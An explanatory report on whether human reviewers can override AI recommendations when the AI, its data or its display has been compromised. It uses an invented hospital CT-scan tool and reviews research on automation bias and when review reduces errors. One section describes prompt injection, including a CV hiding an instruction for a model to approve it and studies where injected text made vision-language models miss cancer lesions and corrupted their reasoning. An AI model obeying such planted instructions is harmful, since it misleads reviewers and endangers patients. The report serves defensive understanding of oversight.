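# Human Override of AI Recommendations When the AI May Be Compromised

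## What human review of AI recommendations is for, and how it can be compromised

Many organisations let an AI system propose a decision and rely on a person to accept or reject it. Banks do this with suspicious payments, public agencies with benefit claims, and hospitals with scans. The person is there to stop bad proposals, which is called human override. This becomes much harder when an attacker has corrupted the AI system, because the person then has to notice something the attacker is trying to hide.

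Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The tool gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage, drafts a report, and moves the likely bleeds to the top of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist must sign every report. For eleven months the tool is right nearly every time. Then someone gets into the hospital's network and alters some of the scans before the tool reads them, to hide the bleeding. The tool rates those patients as clear, and the radiologist keeps signing the reports because the drafts and the speed of the queue seem normal.

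The case is invented but plausible. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports that radiology departments have become particularly vulnerable targets for cyberattacks. *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall* (Iversen, 2026) reports that GE HealthCare found a flaw that could expose users' login details in one of its viewers, a program that displays mammograms and other medical images. According to the recall notice in the database of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, an unauthorised person could potentially use those details to "manipulate data". This is a potential weakness, not evidence of an attack.

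In this report, a *recommendation* is an AI output that proposes a decision which a person may accept or reject; in the hospital, it is the draft report. The *reviewer* is the person who must accept or reject the recommendation before or while it takes effect. An *override* is the reviewer's decision to reject, change or stop what the AI recommends or does. *Compromise* is deliberate corruption of the AI, its data, its display or the means of overriding it, as opposed to an ordinary fault.

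The hospital has lost *decision integrity*. As a working definition, a decision has integrity when nobody has secretly altered the evidence behind it and the person making it is able to decide otherwise. A decision can have integrity and still be wrong, as when a radiologist misreads a genuine scan. Freedom to disagree is not enough for integrity, because the radiologist in the example can write "haemorrhage" on any report and still be deciding on false evidence.

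### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

A hospital can put a person in one of three positions relative to the AI, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens if that person does nothing.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its taxonomy on this causal question. A person who approves each decision is a "gate", because the process produces no decision without their contribution. A person who watches and can intervene is a "switch", because the system produces decisions by default and the person can stop or change one. Any mandatory sign-off counts as a gate, however routine it has become, so the radiologist is a gate for the report she signs. With the same tool, she is a switch for the order of the queue, because the tool rearranges it without anyone's approval and she can at most move a patient back up.

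This difference matters to an attacker because everything goes through when a watcher is absent or busy, whereas reports pile up and somebody complains when the reviewer at a gate is absent. The attacker therefore only has to keep a watcher from learning of the problem. At a gate, the attacker still has to obtain the reviewer's signature, which in the hospital means making the evidence look right.

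The remaining arrangement is review after the decision has taken effect, for instance through daily logs or a weekly audit. The person can change only how the system behaves from then on, and strictly speaking is not a reviewer as defined above. Baum and Laux point out that a delay alone does not put a review in this category. If the hospital held all its reports for an evening check before releasing them, the checker could still stop any of them.

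An audit next week comes too late for the patient whose bleed went unreported, but an auditor can see patterns that a radiologist working through single cases cannot, such as thirty missed bleeds in a month that each looked like bad luck. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a radiology example in which several people share the job of oversight. The radiologist corrects the individual report, clinical safety officers watch the trends, and a clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions. A patient can also prompt a later review. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists examination after someone contests an AI output as a form of human involvement, in a talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar.

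*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies drawbacks in each arrangement. Approval gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the number of cases rises. Watching depends on vigilance, which fades. Review of aggregate performance can handle large volumes but finds harm to individuals late. The book recommends layering the arrangements according to what is at stake. It also notes that approving every step is impossible when the AI is an agent that plans and acts across a long task, so the strongest arrangement is unavailable for an increasingly common kind of system.

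Human review is only as good as the reviewer's judgement. Baum and Laux say that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without real judgement, is part of the decision process and provides no oversight of it.

### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, distinguish a real review from an empty one by whether it reduces risk, which they take to be the purpose of review. They grant that people also want review for accuracy, accountability or trust, and see no obvious conflict between those aims and reducing risk. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they include spotting malicious manipulation among the overseer's tasks.

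Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions from that purpose. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and the person knows about the risk and the action (epistemic access), can decide on the action and carry it out (self-control), and wants to do so (fitting intentions). This argument is conceptual, and no experiment supports it. The way to test it is to remove the conditions one at a time and see whether the review still serves any purpose.

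The reviewer first needs to know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. In the hospital, what the radiologist can learn depends largely on whether the scan she opens has been altered. If the attacker altered only the copy that goes to the tool, the original on her screen still shows the blood, and a careful reading can catch the error. If the attacker altered the scan in the archive, she and the tool both receive the same false image, and reading it more carefully will only make her more confident that the patient is fine.

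A radiologist might not notice that an X-ray was fake. A study that The Straits Times reported in *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* offers some indirect evidence. Seventeen radiologists from 12 hospitals looked at 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. Among those who did not know the study's purpose, 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they told real from fake with a mean accuracy of 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The fakes were wholly synthetic, and a genuine scan with one region altered might be easier or harder to spot. In a working hospital, false scans would also be far rarer than in the study, and nobody would have warned the radiologist about them.

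Now suppose she does know. She sees the bleed and corrects the report, but the emergency department has already acted on the tool's score, or the software accepts her correction and never passes it on. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option", where the person seems able to influence the system but makes no relevant difference. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. The queue creates a milder version of this problem, because a patient whom the tool rated as clear sits near the bottom, and by the time the radiologist opens the scan she may be much less able to help.

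Self-control is the condition people are most likely to take for granted. It requires that the reviewer be able to choose any available course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Eleven months of correct drafts make the work that uneventful. They also increase automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. At four in the morning, the radiologist may have the true scan in front of her and full authority to reject the draft, but still not examine the scan properly.

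A reviewer's intentions can go wrong without malice. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward fast acceptance of AI outputs. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they don't expect to have a good explanation for overriding it. A radiologist with a vague suspicion about an altered scan is in that position because she cannot yet say what is wrong with it.

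The test supports the four conditions. If any one of them is missing, the radiologist's signature still appears on the report, but the patient gains nothing from it. The conditions are weakest where the definitions of power and knowledge rely on the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave the word vague on purpose, because different settings require different amounts, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. That is reasonable, but it makes the conditions hard to apply when an attacker is involved. The radiologist's knowledge was sufficient in the eleventh month but not in the twelfth, although nothing visible to the radiologist had changed.

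Sterz and colleagues also hold that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. So a radiologist who signs a report on a secretly altered scan is not morally responsible for the missed bleed, even though hers is the only name on the report. They caution against reading this as a claim about legal liability. Gaube and colleagues say the most serious danger of badly designed oversight is that it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of human control.

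### Where the compromise can sit

Altered scans are only one possibility. An attacker could corrupt the decision in four places, and they do not all damage the same condition.

| Place | What happens in the hospital | Condition it damages |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The scans are false | Knowledge of the case |
| Model | The tool misreads genuine scans | Knowledge of the system |
| Display or explanation | The screen shows the wrong probability, or highlights the wrong region | Knowledge of the system and of the case |
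| Reviewer or override control | Someone deceives or pressures the radiologist, or her correction has no effect | Self-control or intentions; for the control, power |

Where the compromise occurs also determines what stays intact, and therefore who might notice it. If the model is corrupted, the radiologist still has a genuine scan, but her eleven good months with the tool are no longer evidence that it is reliable, because a different model is now running. If the display is corrupted, the scan and the model are both sound, and a technician who compared the screen with the model's stored output would find the mismatch. False input data is harder to detect, because every component after the alteration works as designed and the tool will pass any test that uses clean scans.

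Damage to a reviewer's knowledge also tends to last longer than damage to their power to act. A doctor who presses an override button that doesn't work has a fair chance of noticing, but nothing similar alerts a doctor who has been given false evidence. The last row of the table is easy to neglect because people think of the reviewer as the protection and forget that the reviewer can fail too. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that oversight itself needs protection, since anyone who wants to undermine a safeguarded AI system has a reason to attack the safeguard.

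### Why some compromise must be expected

There is a good argument that the hospital cannot fully keep attackers out of AI systems built on large language models. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

In prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system acts on them. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. The candidate never had access to the recruiter's system and only had to write something it would later read.

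The title compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a command to the database behind it. Developers can stop that attack by making the database treat whatever a user types as data, never as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, which includes both the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV. Developers can lower the risk by training the model to give priority to the operator or by marking outside material as data, but David C thinks it very possible that nothing will ever remove it. He advises treating prompt injection as a residual risk, using conventional software to limit what the system can do, and considering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

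This is one specialist's hedged judgement about language models. An image classifier that returns only a probability has no instructions to confuse with data, though false scans will still mislead it. The part of the hospital's tool that drafts reports is more exposed if it runs on a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes in images.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* reports that prompt injection raised the share of cancer lesions that GPT-4o missed from 22% to 89%, and the share that Claude-3.5 missed from 17% to 57%. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video. All four lost accuracy under attack, and the most vulnerable fell from 65% to 24%. Every model in both studies was vulnerable, but the exact figures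 are a poor guide to a product that a hospital would buy today, because these are general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced, and in the oncology tests they missed between 17% and 41% of lesions even without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the models' step-by-step reasoning and found that the injected content had corrupted the intermediate observations, not just the final answer. A doctor who checked such a recommendation by reading its reasoning might find nothing wrong, because the conclusion would follow well enough from the false observations.

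## Why people accept wrong recommendations

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation even when accurate evidence against it is available. Psychologists studied the bias in flight simulators in the 1990s because simulators let them compare the computer's advice with the instrument readings.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person does nothing about a problem because the aid gives no alert. In an *error of commission*, the person follows the aid's wrong advice. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) illustrate omission with a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter disagrees with the flight plan. They count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the aid was available. By that standard, the radiologist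 may be showing automation bias if the blood is visible on her own screen, but not if she and the tool received the same false scan.

### The cockpit experiments

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared two types of electronic checklist with the traditional paper one in a simulated flight that involved an engine shutdown. The automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots complied, although cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake, which shows that pilots can choose the wrong engine without automated advice. Jovchevski and colleagues don't give the number of pilots, so it's hard to know how precise the difference is.

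The simulation also included crews who worked from memory. Mosier and colleagues concluded that working from memory discourages people from gathering information, as does a checklist that encourages them to rely on its description of the system's state. This suggests that part of the problem is having any shortcut, whether or not a computer supplies it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a cleaner comparison, in which people did the same simulated flight task with or without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had an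 aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one person followed none, and 23% followed all six.

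The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. The students who used the aid did not think it was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. That goes further than the experiment supports, since the participants were students with two five-minute practice runs. The experiment does show that the aid caused the extra omissions, because both groups faced the same events on the same screen. It shows less about errors of commission, because people without an aid have no wrong instructions to follow.

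Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. On average they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Working with a second person, seeing the word "Verify" added to every instruction, and being told that they must verify each instruction had no significant effect. Explaining the two kinds of error to students lowered the average to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce omissions. A plausible reason is that an instruction on the screen reminds people to check it, whereas nothing reminds them to look for an event the aid has missed.

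### What makes people accept the advice

Accepting wrong recommendations is often called over-reliance. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that this term reflects a misunderstanding of the causes, which are diverse, and that it can lead organisations to choose remedies, such as training, that address only some of them. There are at least four possible causes, and experiments can partly separate them by changing one condition at a time.

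The most basic explanation is that people look at less evidence once a computer has given them an answer. A rival explanation is that they look at the evidence but discount whatever disagrees with the computer. Skitka tested these explanations by giving 70 students all the evidence in a written scenario, in which a flight computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other engine is failing. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. She asked this 18 times in all, varying the reliabilities. On average, the students showed almost no preference for either source, scoring 0.01 on a scale from +1 (always follow the computer) to −1 (always follow the gauges). Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

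The bias disappeared when students were shown both sources together, which suggests that people in the flight task had failed to check their gauges. This support is indirect, because the students answered a questionnaire without operating a joystick or working under time pressure. The average also hides two clusters of scores in the aircraft scenario, where some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

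In the nuclear scenario, students leaned towards whichever source recommended a shutdown, whether it was the computer (0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). They seem to have preferred doing something to doing nothing. The aid in the flight task consistently recommended action, so some of the commission errors may have come from that preference rather than from trust in the computer. In the hospital, where the corrupted tool reports that nothing is wrong, a preference for action might help the patient.

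Another cause is anchoring, where the first answer a person sees pulls their own judgement towards it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people assessed a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another experiment in the review, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that the AI's suggestion influenced people more when they had less time for the final decision. People also trusted themselves more when they had longer to look at the problem before seeing the suggestion. Cognitive forcing relies on the same effect when it makes people commit to a view before they see the recommendation.

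Anchoring is hard to separate from reduced search, because a person who already has an answer has less reason to look for one. It is easier to separate from faith in machines. In an experiment that Gaube and colleagues published in 2021, 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human. As Romeo and Conti describe it, both groups tended to anchor on the advice regardless of its source, and the less expert physicians did so more. The radiologists relied on the AI's advice even though they rated it as lower in quality, so faith in machines can't fully explain why people follow such advice.

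Divided attention is the usual explanation in aviation, where pilots do several things at once. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) include workload and time limits among the conditions that affect automation bias. They also link the bias to complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, and attribute both to too much trust in the automation. The flight experiment supports the view that workload is one contributor among several. Both groups of students had the same tasks, yet those without the aid missed almost nothing, so workload alone was not enough to cause the omissions. If students with the aid had simply moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick task, one might expect them to have done better at it, but they did not do significantly better.

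People also show the bias when they have only one task. Lyell and Coiera (2017) found it in work such as reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and looking for cancer on scans. According to Romeo and Conti's account of these findings, the bias depends more on mental load than on multitasking as such, and it grows as the advice becomes harder to verify. This is a problem for radiology, where verifying a report means reading the scan again. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as bias at all.

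The remaining cause is deference, which means treating the system as a better judge than oneself. Jovchevski and colleagues call it "weak" automation bias when a person follows a system without consulting the evidence against it, and "strong" automation bias when the person knows of that evidence and follows the system anyway. Only the strong form involves deference. Their example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had accepted the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

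Researchers can test for deference by keeping the advice the same and changing its supposed author. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) did this with 319 people in a game about financial cooperation. Romeo and Conti report that participants relied more on advice labelled as coming from an AI than from a human expert, even when it contradicted what they could see of the other player's history. Unlike the X-ray study, this one found that the label mattered. The participants' expertise may explain the difference, or people may credit machines with more skill at financial decisions than at reading images.

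Deference may matter most when contrary evidence is easy to reach. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found in 2000 that believing computers have superior judgement was only weakly related to commission errors. The same belief had strongly predicted compliance in the group's earlier work, where the contrary information was easy to reach. The group explained that effort and vigilance matter more when evidence is hard to obtain. So a benefits officer who has to open three other databases to check a recommendation is more likely to miss an error by not checking, while a radiologist with the scan already on her screen is more exposed to anchoring and deference.

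Some researchers doubt that automation bias explains much of this behaviour. Romeo and Conti discuss three papers that found no evidence of it and reported that people accept advice when it matches what they already think. In one of them, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to decide which teachers should lose their contracts. Participants were more likely to follow a low score from the algorithm when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a Dutch teacher had a similar score. The other two are a study of 124 police officers by Selten and colleagues (2023) and a study of mental health diagnoses by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024).

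Romeo and Conti reply that these papers can't account for people who follow wrong advice despite their reluctance, as the radiologists did with the chest X-rays. This is a fair objection, but the difficulty remains. A reviewer with a firm opinion may well accept only advice that agrees with it, while a reviewer without one adopts the machine's. In the hospital, a radiologist who expects most scans to be clear would sign off either way.

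### Whether expertise protects the reviewer

The best evidence on this question comes from mammography. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. According to Romeo and Conti's figures, accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
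|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups were within three percentage points of each other. A hospital that measured its radiologists' accuracy only while the tool was working well would therefore see almost no difference between those who could resist a bad recommendation and those who could not.

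Experience also protected against only one kind of error. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a wrongly high rating, which the researchers counted as an error of commission, but errors of omission were similar in all three groups. This is compatible with five experiments by Matzen and colleagues (2024) on spotting objects in images, in which people had more trouble noticing that an AI had missed a target than that it had raised a false alarm. Among pilots, experience may even make omissions more likely. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots were more susceptible to them than inexperienced ones. An attacker who hides bleeding causes missed findings, the kind of error where senior radiologists have the least advantage over junior ones.

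Studies outside mammography have found similar results. Bond and colleagues (2018) had 30 physicians interpret ECGs, sometimes with an incorrect automated diagnosis. Romeo and Conti report that the incorrect diagnoses reduced accuracy from about 85% to 42% among physicians training in cardiology, and from about 86% to 27% among the others. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds, Kücking and colleagues (2024) found that people with specific training in wound care, or with better initial diagnostic skills, agreed less often with false recommendations. Skill at the particular task, which is narrower than seniority, seems to help.

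Knowledge of AI is a different kind of expertise with a less straightforward effect. In a study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), 9,000 people identified aircraft in a national security setting with the help of AI recommendations. The study recorded how often they switched their answers after seeing the recommendation. Romeo and Conti report that participants with minimal knowledge of AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew the most relied on it about as much as they should have.

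The proposed explanation is the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. That may be right, but the participants arrived with different levels of AI knowledge, so other differences between them, such as enthusiasm for technology, could also explain the result. Even so, a short introductory course on AI could move staff from the group that distrusts the system to the group that trusts it too much.

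Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They identify trust and task complexity as the main drivers of automation bias, and professional experience and knowledge of the field as the strongest protection against it. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people to select job candidates with an AI dashboard. Telling participants that the AI could make errors led them to check its output more thoroughly, but emphasising their responsibility for the decision, a popular remedy, had no significant effect.

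Explanations do not reliably stop people from accepting wrong recommendations. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of a mammogram that the AI flags as suspicious. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. But in an experiment with 731 people who solved mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance under some conditions. They argue that people value an easy explanation more when the task is hard, which fits the idea that people skip checks that take too much effort.

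The review is more useful for understanding what strengthens the bias than for estimating how common it is. Romeo and Conti selected only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so research on people who trust AI too little was less likely to be included.

### When people reject good advice

The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*. Jovchevski and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) for the finding that people discount, avoid or override an algorithm's advice after they see it make mistakes, even when it has been shown to outperform human judgement. In the hospital, a radiologist who had watched the tool mistake a harmless shadow for a bleed might start to dismiss its correct warnings, which would leave some of her patients worse off even though she appeared to be exercising independent judgement.

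The same person can make both errors at different times, depending largely on what they see first. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022), described by Romeo and Conti, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Experts were more sensitive to this order than novices. They tended to forgive later mistakes if the system started well, but their distrust could last if it started badly. This may be why studies of specialists disagree so much. Küper and colleagues (2025), for instance, found that dermatologists with more medical experience relied more on themselves.

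The circumstances of a decision are a better guide to which error people will make than what they say about the system. The radiologists who disparaged the AI's advice, for example, still followed it. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of just supporting the person's analysis, and when it doesn't indicate its confidence case by case. People are also more prone to automation bias when they are short of time, see the recommendation before forming a view, or have evidence that is laborious to check. Aversion is more likely when the person has recently seen the system fail, knows little about AI, or is confident in a judgement that the advice contradicts.

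People are also more likely to accept recommendations from a system with a good record. Lyell and Coiera's review, as Romeo and Conti summarise it, found that more accurate automation can increase trust and with it the likelihood of automation bias. If that holds for current AI systems, improving a system makes errors rarer but makes reviewers more likely to accept each one that remains. Nearly all of these conditions apply to the radiologist in the twelfth month, including a finished draft that arrives before she has looked at the scan.

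An attacker could exploit automation bias by corrupting a trusted tool. They could also exploit people's aversion to algorithms by making a sound tool fail conspicuously a few times. Staff might then override its correct recommendations even if the attacker did nothing more.

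## When human review reduces errors, and what changes when an attacker chooses them

People accept some wrong recommendations and reject some correct ones, so review reduces errors only if they reject more wrong recommendations than correct ones. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows bleeding, this depends on three numbers.

### The error rate after review

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are correct. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and *f* the false override rate, the share of correct recommendations that they override.

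The AI is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases. Reviewers let a share 1 − c of those errors through, which contributes (1 − a)(1 − c) to the final error rate. The AI is right in the remaining share a, and reviewers turn a share f of those correct answers into errors, which adds af. So:

final error rate = (1 − a)(1 − c) + af

Without review, the error rate would be 1 − a. Review therefore helps when (1 − a)(1 − c) + af is smaller than 1 − a, which simplifies to af < (1 − a)c. The left side is the share of cases that reviewers spoil and the right side is the share that they rescue. Solving for a gives the break-even accuracy:

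a < c / (c + f)

Review adds errors if the AI's accuracy is above the break-even point. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove the same condition in terms of counts, showing that reviewers improve on the AI only if they override more wrong recommendations than correct ones. Reviewers who can't tell the two apart override both at the same rate, so c equals f and the break-even accuracy is 50%. If the AI is right more than half the time, such reviewers add errors on average unless they accept every recommendation.

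A very accurate AI also leaves reviewers little to correct. If it is right in 95% of 10,000 cases, there are only 500 errors. Reviewers who override more than 1,000 of its recommendations will make more errors than the AI, however good their judgement, because most of their overrides will replace correct recommendations.

All of this assumes two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one gives the right one. With three or more, a radiologist could replace one wrong diagnosis with another, and the formula would make review look better than it is.

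### Ten thousand scans

Suppose the hospital's radiologists catch 40% of the tool's wrong recommendations and override 3% of its correct ones. Without the tool, they would misread 12% of scans. The table applies these invented numbers to 10,000 scans at three levels of AI accuracy.

| AI accuracy | Errors by the AI alone | Wrong recommendations let through | Correct recommendations overridden | Errors after review | Errors by people alone |
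|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 300 | 285 | 585 | 1,200 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 600 | 270 | 870 | 1,200 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 1,800 | 210 | 2,010 | 1,200 |

When the AI is 95% accurate, review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%, because the radiologists correct 200 of its errors but introduce 285 new ones. When the AI is 70% accurate, review cuts the error rate from 30% to 20.1%, but the same radiologists would have got only 12% wrong without the AI.

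Human review should pass two tests. Reviewed decisions should be better than the AI's decisions alone, or the reviewers are adding nothing. They should also be no worse than the decisions of people working alone, or the AI is doing harm. With these catch and false override rates, the hospital passes the first test when the AI's accuracy is below 93.0% (0.40 divided by 0.43), and the second when it is at least 84.2%, the point at which 0.6(1 − a) + 0.03a equals 0.12.

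A hospital that judged its radiologists by how many errors they caught would rate them highest when the tool was 70% accurate. They would catch 1,200 errors, six times as many as at 95% accuracy, but patients would still be better off without the tool.

The hospital may still be right to keep review when the tool is 95% accurate, because the formula counts all errors equally and a missed bleed is usually worse than a false alarm. If the errors radiologists remove are on average more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the errors they add (285 divided by 200), review reduces harm even though it increases the number of errors.

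Review adds 85 errors per 10,000 scans when the tool is 95% accurate and prevents 990 when it is only 70% accurate. If the tool spent more than about 29 days a year at 70% and the rest at 95%, review would reduce the year's total errors. Switching the tool off on the bad days would reduce the total further, but the hospital would have to know which days those were.

### How often review beats the AI in experiments

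*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to review as described here.

They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64. Their average gain over the AI alone was 0.30, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.62, so there may be no gain. Combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

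In decision tasks scored by accuracy, people and AI together beat the AI alone in 165 of 315 results (52%), and beat whichever of the two was more accurate alone in 140 (44%). These counts include differences of any size, and several results can come from one experiment. Still, they suggest that adding a person to an AI was about as likely to make its decisions worse as to make them better.

The result depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The AI was stronger in 249 of the 370 results, and in those, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone by about 0.53. When people were stronger, the combination tended to beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), who used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and people with the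 AI reached 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and reached 90% with its help.

The hypothesis is that skilled reviewers gain so much because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the formula, skill would raise the catch rate and lower the false override rate. This is a problem for a hospital that bought the tool because it outperforms its radiologists, since review has most often made an AI's decisions worse when the AI was better than its reviewers.

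The experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found that combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, based on 1,955 results from 420 papers. The combinations did worse than the better of people and AI by 0.35, but only 171 results included the AI's performance alone. The human audits covered just 30 papers at each stage, so some extraction errors probably remain. Still, the findings agree with the 2024 figures, which is a reason to think that the problem isn't confined to older systems.

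Both meta-analyses found signs that small studies or publication bias may exaggerate the gain over people alone, so outperforming unaided people may be harder than the results suggest.

Reviewers can improve on an AI's judgements only where it is wrong and they are right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that this was true of only 8.9% of items. Combining the human and AI judgements improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

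Meta-analyses of overall performance don't give catch rates, but we can sometimes work them out. Schoeffer and colleagues reconstructed how often participants in earlier experiments followed or overrode correct and wrong recommendations. For one condition of an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021), their figures imply a catch rate of about 13% and a false override rate of about 15%, which put the break-even accuracy at about 46%. The AI was 67% accurate, so it would have done better without the participants.

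Results from the baseline condition of a 2024 experiment by Schoeffer and others imply that participants caught about 50% of the AI's wrong recommendations and wrongly overrode about 33% of its correct ones. They still raised accuracy from 57% to just under 60%, which was possible because the AI was only slightly better than chance. Outperforming the AI alone is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are good at their job.

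A reviewer can also outperform the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI gets seven out of ten cases right, and a reviewer follows seven recommendations chosen at random and overrides the other three, the reviewer has an 18% chance of beating the AI.

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Two groups of reviewers can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how well they protect against a failing AI. In a hypothetical case from Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is 70% accurate and both groups are 60% accurate. One group follows only 30% of the AI's recommendations, all of them correct, so it catches every error but also overrides many correct recommendations. The other follows 90% and overrides only correct recommendations, so it catches no errors.

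If a compromise lowers the AI's accuracy to 50% and the reviewers' behaviour stays the same, the formula gives error rates of 29% for the suspicious group and 57% for the trusting group. A hospital that knew only that its reviewers were 60% accurate could not tell which group it had. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring people's responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately.

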